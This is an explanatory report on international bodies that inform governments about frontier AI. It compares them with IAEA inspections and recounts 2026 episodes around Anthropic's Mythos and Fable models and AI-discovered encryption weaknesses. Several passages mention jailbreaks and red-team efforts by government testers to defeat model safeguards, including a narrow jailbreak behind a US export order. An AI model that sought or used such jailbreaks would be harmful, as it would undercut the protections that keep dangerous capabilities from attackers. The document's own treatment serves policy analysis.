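# International bodies that monitor AI and inform governments without regulating

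## What an informing body does and why states know different amounts

Governments learn about artificial intelligence from the companies that build it, from their own scientists and spies, from universities and from the press. Since 2025 they have also had international institutions that are meant to inform them but cannot give orders to governments or companies. The International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report), a review of research led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, first appeared in full in January 2025. That August, the UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel).

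An informing body is an international institution that collects, tests or assesses evidence and reports it to governments. Unlike a regulator, it has no power to set binding rules or impose penalties. If a new AI model could help an amateur break into a bank's network, for example, a regulator could order the developer to hold the model back, while an informing body could only tell finance ministries, which would then decide how to respond.

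### Five tasks and three powers

Informing covers five tasks. A body can collect data, for instance by keeping a register of AI accidents. It can test a system by running its own experiments instead of relying on other people's results. It can assess research by having experts read what others have published and state what is known, and with what confidence. It can warn of a particular danger before anyone has had time to write a full study. And it can brief officials, meeting with them to explain a finding and answer questions, often confidentially.

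Few bodies do all five. The Safety Report assesses research but does not give advice. Its 2026 edition proposes no specific policies, according to *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, a summary by the civil society project CADE.

An international body might have the power to set rules, compel access or impose penalties, and it can have one of these powers without the others, though people often assume they go together. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board can subpoena an airline's records after a crash but cannot fine the airline or ground its fleet. Similarly, treaties oblige states to admit nuclear inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but only the UN Security Council can impose sanctions on a state that cheats. An informing body can therefore have compulsory access without becoming a regulator.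 Such a body may learn a great deal even if, as critics often complain, it cannot punish anyone, whereas one that depends on volunteers sees only what they choose to show.

Writers on AI institutions separate informing from regulating in slightly different ways. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) groups consensus-building on opportunities and risks with research and the spread of technology. It places setting standards, helping states apply them, monitoring compliance and controlling inputs such as chips in a second group, called rulemaking and enforcement. Monitoring is hard to classify because an inspector who reports whether a state has kept its promise is informing, but about a rule that someone else made. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review of seven institutional models, likewise separates scientific consensus-building from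 enforcement, and describes the first as providing a knowledge base for decisions without recommending which decisions to make.

### Frontier models, evaluations and access

Governments most want to know about frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. A single general-purpose model can write software, answer chemistry questions and draft letters. Its developer trains it on vast amounts of data instead of programming its abilities one by one, so not even the developer has a full list of them when training ends, and someone has to test the model to find out what it can do.

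An informing body examines AI models through evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. In a simple cybersecurity evaluation, testers give the model a program with a hidden flaw and record how often the model finds the flaw and whether it can exploit it. Other evaluations test the model's safeguards, the protections a developer adds so that the model refuses dangerous requests. A trick that gets around safeguards is called a jailbreak, and it is narrow if it works for one kind of request and universal if it works for nearly all.

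All of this requires model access, which is permission to use or examine a model closely enough to test it, often before its release. An ordinary subscription is not enough, because it provides only the finished product with its protections switched on, and only after public release. The developer decides who gets model access unless the model is open-weight, meaning that the developer has published its trained parameters and anyone with the hardware can run and examine it.

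A few governments have built testing institutes to make use of such access. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has voluntary agreements with major developers to evaluate models before release for national security risks, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. According to the developer Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat the safeguards of its model Fable 5 before its launch in 2026.

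Companies also test their own models. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted at least 12 companies with published safety frameworks, more than double the number a year before. But a framework describes the tests a developer plans to run, and publishing one does not oblige the developer to publish the results. According to CADE, the 2026 edition also cautions that evaluations before release do not always predict how a model behaves in use, and that developers often keep control over key information.

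### Three gaps in knowledge

Economists call it information asymmetry when one party knows facts that matter to another's decision and the other cannot easily find them out. In frontier AI, this occurs between a developer and its home government (that of the country where it is based), between that government and all others, and between rival powers.

A developer and its home government each know things the other does not. An executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 invites developers to give the US government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release to trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, so the government sees only what a developer agrees to show it. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a note from the law firm Taft, quotes a clause ruling out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance,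 or permitting" requirement. Officials, in turn, hold intelligence that they do not share with developers, and the order directs them to keep their benchmark for cyber capabilities classified.

This gap can lead one side to regard the other's decision as baseless. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and a sister model, Mythos 5. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and it judged that other public models could do the same things without one. Because it could not check nationalities in real time, it shut off both models for everyone, and the public had no access to Fable 5 until 1 July. Anthropic is not a neutral source, and the government may have known more than it disclosed. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's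 advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government lifted the controls after Anthropic promised, among other things, to report malicious activity to it, which would give the government a new source of information.

Other governments have less access. Foreign institutions cannot compel a private American company to give them access to its models, as ORF Middle East pointed out in May 2026, and the US government can withdraw access that a company offers. In June, after weeks of negotiation, Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos, but the export order cancelled the offer within days. The London think tank Chatham House argued in *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) that shutting out allies and foreign testing institutes weakens the evidence that everyone would need in a shared emergency. Excluded states also have a more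 immediate problem, because they must prepare their banks and hospitals for a capability they have not been able to measure.

Rival powers often hide information from each other deliberately. Each side may want to reassure the other that it is keeping within some limit, but proving it would mean opening its laboratories to an adversary, who could learn a good deal from the visit. Each also fears that the other will cheat in secret. Ho and colleagues suggest that, if states ever negotiate something like an arms control treaty for AI, the fear of cheating may make some of them especially reluctant to join, and some may also worry that inspectors will expose their secrets. They add that information security rules and automated monitoring of large training runs could ease the second worry. But they call negotiations on verification (outside checks that parties are keeping their commitments) always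 fraught and often unsuccessful, and cite the Biological Weapons Convention as a case where such negotiations failed. When they fail, the agreement goes without inspections or is never reached. Meanwhile, governments plan for the worst. Chatham House lists anxiety about China's access to advanced models among the forces behind American policy in 2026, along with a lack of clarity about what the technology can do, which surely adds to the anxiety.

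### What an informing body could be for

Advocates claim four benefits, one of which is a shared factual basis for negotiation. *International AI Institutions* says that a body that builds scientific consensus aims to create common knowledge among states, which may then lead them to act at home or reach agreements abroad. Common knowledge requires each state to know that the others know the same thing. If Brazil and Japan have each privately concluded that a type of model is dangerous, neither can build a proposal on that conclusion until it knows that the other agrees. A public report that both have accepted shows each of them that the other does.

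An informing body can also give early warning. Ho and colleagues observe that some dangers may call for international action before they occur, and that states have no widely accepted account of where AI development is heading. A Global AI Observatory, proposed in 2023, would have pooled incident reports from around the world for similar reasons.

The third benefit is help for low-capacity states, those with few or no government experts able to test a frontier model. These include some rich countries. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) notes that advanced chips, computing infrastructure and AI capabilities remain concentrated mainly in the United States and China. A ministry without computing power or staff can do little with access to a model. A 2026 appeal published by NUS, the National University of Singapore, calls for an international agency to maintain a global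 evidence base and help governments build regulatory capacity, so that it is "not confined to wealthy states".

The last and most ambitious claim is that better information will make rivals misjudge each other less. It also has the weakest support. In their table of functions and objectives, Ho and colleagues credit compliance monitoring and control of inputs with helping to manage geopolitical risk, but not consensus-building. The distinction makes sense because a panel that reviews published research can tell Washington and Beijing what both could already read, but their suspicions concern what the other has not published. To calm rivals, an informing body probably needs access to things they would rather hide, and they are least likely to grant that access.

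### Leicht's awareness gap

Anton Leicht, who studies the geopolitics of AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that many governments fail to act even on publicly available information. His June 2025 essay *The Awareness Gap* concerns middle powers, which he defines as advanced economies without a strong independent position in AI, roughly the G20 without the United States and China. He argues that these countries underestimate how fast AI is advancing and how much it will matter, and that they do not bargain for access to chips and models because they do not know what it will be worth to them.

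Leicht's main evidence is the Biden administration's "diffusion framework", which sorted countries into three tiers and limited exports of advanced AI chips by tier. It put India in the second tier and split the European Union between tiers, which endangered any joint European computing project. Leicht expected outrage, or at least negotiation, but the matter stayed at fairly low official levels and drew no meaningful public reaction. The United Arab Emirates was the exception. It saw that it had money for chips and energy to run them, and it negotiated an export deal that the old rules would have blocked.

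Leicht thinks that buyers' ignorance also hurts the seller, the United States. A country that does not understand what it needs will not make lasting concessions to get it, so the United States fails to win the stable partnerships it wants. Countries that realize late what they need may turn to China on poor terms, or try to obstruct AI progress because they have nothing to gain from it.

Telling governments more may not help. Leicht reports that visits by the chief executives of AI companies left many European policymakers more wary of grand claims about AI, because they suspected a sales pitch. In *The Delhi Gap*, written after the February 2026 AI summit in Delhi, he says that the distance between the frontier companies and most governments was wider than he had expected, and that believers take reports of new capabilities as confirmation while sceptics take them as hype. He thinks that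 only visible effects, such as accidents or lost jobs, will change minds, and that they will come too late for governments to get a good bargain. By then a government may have sold a chip-equipment maker cheaply, or spent years on a national model that never catches up.

Leicht's argument has some weaknesses. The story about the executives rests on conversations, not a survey. Public silence over the chip tiers does not prove that governments were unaware of them, and those that did nothing lost little because the Trump administration soon rescinded the framework. Leicht also openly assumes that frontier capability will be strategically indispensable. A government may instead expect cheaper, slightly older models to be good enough, and that view need not come from ignorance. But he has a good record on the risk of losing access. The 2025 essay warned that Washington might one day restrict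 who could use American models at all, while conceding that the administration seemed disinclined to do so yet. The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came just under a year later.

### Credibility, relevance and legitimacy

The European officials who discounted the executives were using a rule of thumb familiar to researchers who study scientific advice. Most people cannot check an expert claim themselves, so they judge it "by proxy", based on who took part, the organisation's record, and whether interests or science seem to have determined the result. Cash, Clark and colleagues described this in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (2002), which studied cases including American water management, El Niño forecasts and North Atlantic fisheries. They followed it with a journal article, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), and their three tests of salience,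 credibility and legitimacy have since become a standard way to judge advice to governments.

Information is credible if the people who must use it find it scientifically plausible and technically adequate. It is relevant, or "salient", if it bears on a decision they face and arrives in time for it. A farmer, for example, needs to know when the rain will come as well as how much will fall. Information is legitimate if its users believe the process that produced it was fair and took their concerns and circumstances into account.

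Advice has to be relevant, credible and legitimate enough all at once. The Global Biodiversity Assessment, a large scientific review, answered questions that the parties to the biodiversity treaty were not asking, and they largely ignored it. The UN's climate panel worked hard to be credible in its early years, with peer review and careful vetting of authors, but still ran into trouble when participants from developing countries asked why so few of their scientists were involved.

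The tests are hard to pass because, as Cash and colleagues found, efforts to meet one can undermine another. Letting officials help choose the questions makes the answers more relevant, but it can make the science look political. Keeping officials out protects the science but risks producing a report that nobody needs. Different audiences also apply the tests differently, so a finding that satisfies the US government may not satisfy the Indian government.

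For AI, the sharpest conflict is over who should write the findings. Ho and colleagues want an international commission to choose experts at the cutting edge of the technology, but many of them work for the companies whose claims the commission would have to judge. Without them, the commission may miss what is happening inside the laboratories, but including them gives officials who already suspect a sales pitch a reason to stop reading its findings.

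## Who was told first in 2026: Claude Mythos Preview and the cryptography findings

In 2026, experts inside the frontier companies told governments about dangerous capabilities, but the companies and the US government chose which governments to tell. In April, Anthropic gave a few dozen organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds exploitable flaws in software, and most governments learned of it from the news. Later in the year, Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about weaknesses in encryption that the internet relies on. Other countries heard that the weaknesses existed, but not what they were. In November, Anthropic published separate results about encryption, with proofs that anyone could check.

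### The restricted release of Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April but did not put it on sale. It gave the model to members of its Project Glasswing programme to find and fix flaws in their own software. According to The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic announces Project Glasswing, powered by its new frontier model* (2026), nine of the 11 launch partners were technology companies, including Microsoft, Apple, Google and Cisco. The other two were the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations also received access. Anthropic had briefed US agencies beforehand.

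The restriction was defensive. A model that can find a flaw for a program's owner can find the same flaw for an attacker, and the owner needs time to fix it and get the fix to users. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026), Anthropic warned that the model might be used for cyberattacks if software makers could not first test it against their own defences. Mythos had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The software developer Willison (2026) accepted the company's reasoning in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

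The choice of partners also made some sense. When Microsoft repairs Windows, a ministry in Nairobi gets the repair too, though nobody there has used the model. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Much of the benefit presumably went to people outside the programme. But partners like Apple and Cisco were not going to look for flaws in software that only one country or one bank uses, such as a tax agency's own records system.

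All the launch partners were American, and JPMorganChase was the only bank among them. Supervisors in London and Frankfurt therefore had to decide how urgently their banks should prepare for a model that an American competitor was already using. Anthropic later extended access to UK banks. A request from Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), led to briefings through the FSB, which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the major economies. Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, demanded equal access, and the European Commission still had no access in late April.

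| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who could use the model or learn about it |
|---|---|---|
| Before 7 April | Anthropic briefs US agencies | US government |
| 7 April | Project Glasswing begins | 11 launch partners and more than 40 other organisations |
| Following weeks | Anthropic extends access to UK banks, and briefings take place through the FSB | UK banks, and finance officials from FSB members |
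| Late April | The European Commission still lacks access | No change |
| 2 June | Project Glasswing expands | About 150 more organisations |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The public (Fable 5) and trusted partners (Mythos 5 with fewer safeguards) |
| 12 June | The US government bars foreign nationals from both new models | Nobody, because Anthropic shuts both off |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns | The public |

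The June expansion followed weeks of work with existing partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government. Anthropic's home government therefore helped decide how access would expand even before the export order. The release a week later widened access less than it might seem because, according to the personal website mythos.one, Fable 5 passes high-risk requests to Claude Opus 4.8, while Mythos 5 lifts those safeguards in some fields for trusted partners. A government that wanted to measure the danger needed the version that still required an invitation. The European Union was about to be invited when the export order cancelled the offer.

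That month the Five Eyes allies (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued an unusual joint warning about frontier AI and cyberattacks. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. Any government could read the warning, but it named no AI company. A finance ministry could learn from it that preparation was urgent, but very little about what to prepare for.

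Less is known about governments outside the G20 than about any others. A few, including Singapore and Switzerland, belong to the FSB and so could have received its briefings. The FSB also consults about 70 other jurisdictions through regional groups, but no public evidence shows that the Mythos briefings reached them. Most governments outside the G20 probably got only the news reports, software updates and Five Eyes warning that the general public got.

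### Choosing among states

Critics can fairly object that a private company was choosing among states by criteria that outsiders could not see. Anthropic publicly explained why it kept the list short, but not why British banks should come before the European Commission. A government without access could not tell whether it had failed a security test, was waiting in a queue or had not asked the right person.

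Giving all 193 UN members equal access to Mythos would have been a poor remedy, though, because it would have defeated the purpose of restricting the model. Every additional holder could misuse it or have it stolen, and some governments run hacking operations of their own.

A government can need to know what a model does without needing to use it. On 7 April, a body that informs governments could have given every finance ministry the same briefing that a well-connected few received later: which kinds of software were affected, how much skill an attacker would need, and how soon other developers were likely to have a similar model. It could also have published the criteria for access and kept a list of who had asked. None of this requires handing over the model. The FSB, whose recommendations do not bind its members, in effect did part of this for one industry after a member asked.

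Such a body would still have depended on the goodwill of Anthropic and the US government. The June order applied to foreign nationals, so an international staff that had been testing the new models would have lost access to them overnight. A briefing would not have fixed any software either, but a ministry with no security engineers would have known earlier that it had a problem, which is useful if it can hire help or ask an ally.

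### Lattice results with proofs attached

The lattice results Anthropic published on 30 November raised a different difficulty, because everyone received them at once but few people could understand them. Encryption relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve. A large quantum computer could solve the problems behind much of today's encryption, so the US standards agency, NIST, has approved replacements called post-quantum standards. Two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

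An unreleased Claude model had found a new quantum attack on some of these lattice problems, along with results that supported the security of other lattice systems. Anthropic showed the work to the US government and outside cryptographers before publishing it (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). The cryptographers belonged to the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), and several received the papers on 16 November. CIRG published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) the same day the papers came out.

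The attack is "quasi-polynomial", meaning that its running time grows roughly like *n* raised to a multiple of log *n*, where *n* is the size of the lattice's structured parts and the number of parts, *k*, is held fixed. If that multiple were 1, doubling *n* from 256 to 512 would raise the number of steps from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹, while an attack that takes 2ⁿ steps would go from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹². The new attack's advantage over such an attack therefore increases quickly as *n* grows. But ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep *n* at 256 and become stronger by adding parts, which makes the new attack much slower. CIRG estimated that it would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against the smallest versions of the standards. Older attacks need far fewer operations but are still impractical.

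CIRG expected the attack to improve but still recommended continuing the move to post-quantum encryption. It also urged NIST to standardise systems based on more varied mathematics. On 1 December, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explained in plain terms that the algorithms do not break lattice-based cryptography. *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* (Woollacott, 2026) reported that by 2 December Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had advised organisations to keep to their existing timetables. NIST announced on 3 December that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. Within four days, a ministry with no cryptographers therefore had four free and consistent expert assessments.

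The experts could work quickly partly because the proofs were in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. Anyone can download such a proof and run the check, including a government that distrusts Anthropic or the United States. Someone must still confirm that the theorem written in Lean is the claim people care about. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a blog post about earlier findings, makes this point and compares kinds of evidence. Those findings, described in Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, included an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. The attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of HAWK, so an outsider can run the code and see whether it recovers the secret keys. A subtler attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, was harder to check.

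A Lean proof also verifies only the result it proves. Anthropic told CIRG that it had found no improvement in attacks by ordinary, non-quantum computers on any mainstream lattice system. This may be the most reassuring part of the episode, but outsiders have to take it on trust, because nobody can prove that they searched hard and found nothing. CIRG asked AI companies to disclose what they had tried, which systems had resisted and how much effort they had spent on each. An informing body could usefully collect and compare these records across companies, though it would have added little to what volunteers did in two weeks on the lattice attack itself.

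### Weaknesses that most states had to take on trust

The other findings came with no papers. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google began private talks in the summer with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency (NSA), which both makes and breaks codes for the US government. The companies told officials that AI was progressing far faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Constantin (2026) relayed this account from the news site Axios in *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute*.

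The public heard on 2 December, when the NSA and two other US bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption in current use. They said there was no "immediate and widespread threat", but in a separate notice that day the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. Anthropic's lattice papers were two days old, so it was also unclear whether the warning was about them.

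The next day, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, told journalists that the discovery was separate from Anthropic's research, concerned algorithms now in use, and was new and valid. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the NCSC had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. Whitehouse would not name the algorithms or say whether an attack would need a quantum computer. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies had consulted the US government on what to disclose and when, and were withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

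| Audience | Lattice results | Weaknesses in encryption now in use |
|---|---|---|
| US government | Before publication | Private talks from the summer, with exact dates withheld |
| Outside cryptographers | From 16 November, for several members of CIRG | No papers to examine |
| UK cyber agency | Gave a public assessment by 2 December | Learned through classified channels, by 3 December |
| General public | Papers and proofs on 30 November | Their existence on 2 December, and who found them on 5 December |

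The NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research before it warned the public, according to KIberblick's *NSA bat OpenAI und Anthropic um Forschungspause* (2026), a German summary of reports in the New York Times and the Financial Times. Any further work was to stay within a small team that coordinated closely with the agency. It is unclear whether both companies complied, and the joint statement of 5 December announced no pause. Constantin also relays Axios's report that the NSA reviews unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. If that is right, the US government both knows about these models and has power over them, and other states may not find out when it uses that knowledge or power.

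Partial information caused its own problems. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) reported in *The world is not ending* that Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged while shares in cybersecurity companies soared. One US official felt the need to say that people did not have to hoard food. In Switzerland, an article in the trade magazine Netzwoche, *NSA drängt auf raschen Wechsel zur Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* (2026), said it was unclear which methods were at risk and how urgent the danger was.

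Even the parties that knew most set very different deadlines. Anthropic and OpenAI moved the deadline for switching their own systems from several years out to the first half of 2027. The NSA told operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up immediately. Britain kept its end-of-2030 target for the highest-priority systems, though Whitehouse stressed that the date was not optional. These differences may be reasonable, since a spy agency's information must stay secret for decades and adversaries are already storing encrypted messages to read later. But a government that does not know what the weakness is cannot work out which deadline suits its own hospitals and tax records.

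### Trusting the NSA

Such a foreign government has some reason to doubt what the NSA tells it. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 led many cryptographers to conclude that the agency had planted a weakness in a standard for generating random numbers that NIST later withdrew. The NSA also reads other countries' messages, so it has an interest in some weaknesses staying unrepaired.

Yet in December the agency was urging people to repair one. According to Constantin, it did so sooner than even the companies had expected. The post-quantum standards it recommends are public, and cryptographers everywhere have had the chance to attack them. The companies are also paying to move their own systems early, which is better evidence than a press release. So a sceptical government has good reason to accept that it should move to the new standards, but no way to check how urgent the move is.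 Britain's confirmation helps a little, but other countries may not consider it independent, because the NCSC heard about the discovery from the United States.

In principle, a company can prove that it has found an attack without explaining how it works. If the attack is practical, outsiders can set a challenge, such as a message to decrypt, and see whether the company succeeds. That would not work here if the companies are right that they still lack the computing power to carry out the attack. Another option is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows a checker that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. But the checker must know the statement, which here would probably identify the vulnerable algorithm, and the companies and agencies have refused to name it.

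In a December article, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, a co-inventor of zero-knowledge proofs, argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research. She wrote that nobody can assume discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. This also limits the case for secrecy, because hiding the method allows time for repairs only until someone else finds it, and the least-informed countries may make the worst use of that time. Anthropic and OpenAI cite her article in defence of their testing, while keeping their own methods secret.

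An informing body with access to the secret could have explained on 2 December that the warning had nothing to do with the lattice papers, sparing governments a day of guessing. It could also have asked cryptographers from several countries, sworn to secrecy, to examine the findings and state publicly whether they were valid and how soon an attack might become practical. The Brazilian or Indian government might find such a panel more credible than the NSA. But the United States would have to agree to let foreigners see the findings, and according to Constantin, US intelligence officials fear that China could steal the companies' work.

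More detailed advice would be harder to give safely, because telling a ministry which systems to replace first hints at which algorithm is weak. The NSA's guidance of 2 December told operators to remove several unapproved encryption methods, including some that cryptocurrencies use. Matishak and Martin pointed out that it did not describe any of them as broken, but investors or hackers could still have treated the list as a clue to which methods were weak.

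## The International Atomic Energy Agency: information from inspection

Governments that wanted to judge the encryption findings of December 2026 had nobody they could send to examine them. By contrast, most states agreed decades ago to let foreign officials inspect their nuclear material. The IAEA, founded in 1957 to promote nuclear energy and limit its military use, sends inspectors into power stations, fuel plants and laboratories to measure the uranium and plutonium inside.

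The IAEA cannot stop a state from building a bomb. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) points out that it can only pass what it learns to its members and the UN Security Council. But the agency does more than inform, and no AI body has rights comparable to its own. A state that signs a safeguards agreement must declare its nuclear material and admit inspectors, and the agency's board can formally find that state in breach.

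### From declaration to referral

The agency calls its system of declarations, measurements and inspections "safeguards", a term unrelated here to the protections that developers put on AI models. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) requires all members to place all their nuclear material under safeguards, except the five nuclear powers it recognises: the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom.

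A state first declares its facilities, their design and how much nuclear material each one holds. Iran has declared 22 facilities and one smaller location, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026). The current rule requires a state to submit the design of a new facility as soon as it decides to build it. The older rule normally gave states until 180 days before nuclear material was due to arrive, when the building might be nearly finished. Iran stopped following the current rule in February 2021, and no other state with significant nuclear activities and the same type of agreement refuses to apply it.

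Inspectors then check the facility's records, a task called material accountancy. They take the amount the facility held at the start of a period, add what arrived, subtract what left, and compare the result with what they find. If a store began the year with 100 kg of plutonium, received 30 kg and shipped 50 kg, it should now hold 80 kg. If the inspectors find only 72 kg, the operator has to explain the missing 8 kg. This method works well for countable items, such as fuel rods, but less well in large plants that handle powders and liquids, because every measurement has some error. In a plant that processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, an error of 1% comes to 80 kg.

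Seals and cameras cover the time between visits. An unbroken seal on a container shows that nobody has opened it since the last inspection, so inspectors need not measure the contents again. The agency calls this continuity of knowledge. If someone removes a camera or keeps inspectors out, that continuity is lost, the earlier measurements gradually become less reliable, and inspectors have to measure everything again.

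During an inspection, inspectors count items, weigh containers, measure radiation, take samples and check that the building still matches its declared design. The IAEA (2025) reported carrying out more than 3,000 such activities at more than 1,300 facilities. Inspectors also wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, which laboratories check for particles of uranium or plutonium too small to see. The mix of isotopes in a uranium particle shows how enriched it is, even if the rest of the material left the building years ago. This environmental sampling found uranium traces at undeclared sites in Iran, which led to a long investigation that Iran has not helped to resolve.

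These methods work best at places a state has declared. Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared sites and found nothing wrong, while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme elsewhere, including in other buildings at a complex they visited. In response, the agency's board approved a model Additional Protocol in 1997. A state that adopts it reports on more of its nuclear industry, such as uranium mines and factories that make centrifuge parts, and lets inspectors visit more places at short notice. The protocol is voluntary, even for states with a full safeguards agreement.

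Each year the agency draws a conclusion about every state for which it has enough evidence, and the wording depends on how much its inspectors could see. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states, of which 137 had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force. For 75 of those, it concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. For 61 others, it could conclude this only about the material the states had declared. A government with no nuclear experts can therefore read one sentence about a neighbour and learn what the agency concluded and how much it was able to check.

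Article XII.C of the agency's Statute sets out what happens if inspectors find a breach. They report it to the director general, who passes the report to the Board of Governors. The board has 35 member states. According to Wasil and colleagues, 13 seats go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the general conference of all members elects the other 22. The board calls on the state to remedy the breach and reports its non-compliance to all members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. The board can also cut off the agency's technical help, and the agency can suspend a member's rights, but a state determined to build a bomb can tolerate both penalties.

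### How much material, and how fast

The agency decides how often to inspect by estimating how much material a state would need for a bomb and how long it would take to make one. It calls this amount a significant quantity, which its 2022 glossary defines as roughly the amount with which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, gives the definition and values. The detection goals below come from an older edition of the glossary, held by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and apply to states that have no Additional Protocol or where the agency has not ruled out undeclared activities.

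| Material | Significant quantity | Goal for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium separated from spent fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | One month |
| Plutonium still inside spent fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | Three months |
| Fresh highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Low-enriched uranium (below 20%) | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, from less than 1% in natural uranium. Highly enriched uranium is nearly ready for a weapon. A state with low-enriched uranium must enrich it further, and a state with spent fuel must first extract the plutonium chemically. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that the glossary assumes the state has already built the necessary plants,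 tested the process and made every other part of the bomb. Under that assumption, the detection time roughly equals the time needed to convert the material.

Iran's stockpile shows how to use these numbers. The agency estimated that on 13 June 2025 Iran held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kg. At 60%, the full amount contains about 265 kg of uranium-235. Dividing by 25 gives 10.6 significant quantities, which matches Director General Rafael Grossi's warning that the stockpile could supply as many as ten bombs. One significant quantity is about 42 kg of this material, less than a tenth of the total. Iran also had 6,024.4 kg of uranium enriched up to 5%, which contains at most 301 kg of uranium-235, or about four significant quantities. Inspectors would have up to a year to notice if one of those went missing.

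The thresholds are conventions, and some critics want lower ones. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium, and a skilled designer today might need less. But with a rough number that everyone has accepted, inspectors still know how often to visit, and a small state can see when a visit is overdue.

### Intelligence and the disclosure dilemma

The agency has no spies, so it often depends on others to tell it where to look. An Iranian opposition group publicly exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and inspections followed. In 1993 the United States let the agency show its board secret satellite photographs of two sites in North Korea that appeared to hold undeclared nuclear waste. The board demanded access, and North Korea responded by announcing it would leave the NPT.

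Governments are reluctant to share intelligence because it can expose how they obtained it. A photograph reveals how sharp a satellite's camera is, and a detail from a meeting may reveal who was in the room. In *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020), the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson call this a disclosure dilemma. A state may want others to know about a violation but keep quiet to protect its source. If an international institution can keep secrets, the state can give it the evidence privately. The institution can then check the evidence, ask its own questions and publish a conclusion without the original material.

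Carnegie and Carson studied intelligence that states gave to the IAEA. They found that after the agency improved its protection of secrets, governments shared more and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. The increase in sharing is easier to believe, since an intelligence service would be unlikely to hand over a secret it expected to become public. The fall in suspected facilities is harder to interpret, because the agency was tightening inspections in the same period and the Cold War had just ended.

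Carnegie and Carson also recognise that secrecy gives well-informed states a subtle influence. A country with good satellites can supply evidence against its rivals but not its friends, and other members cannot see what it left out. Even if every item is true, the agency may scrutinise the countries that worry the United States more than it scrutinises others. Inspectors can reduce this problem by checking what they receive against their own measurements, which a panel that only reads documents cannot do.

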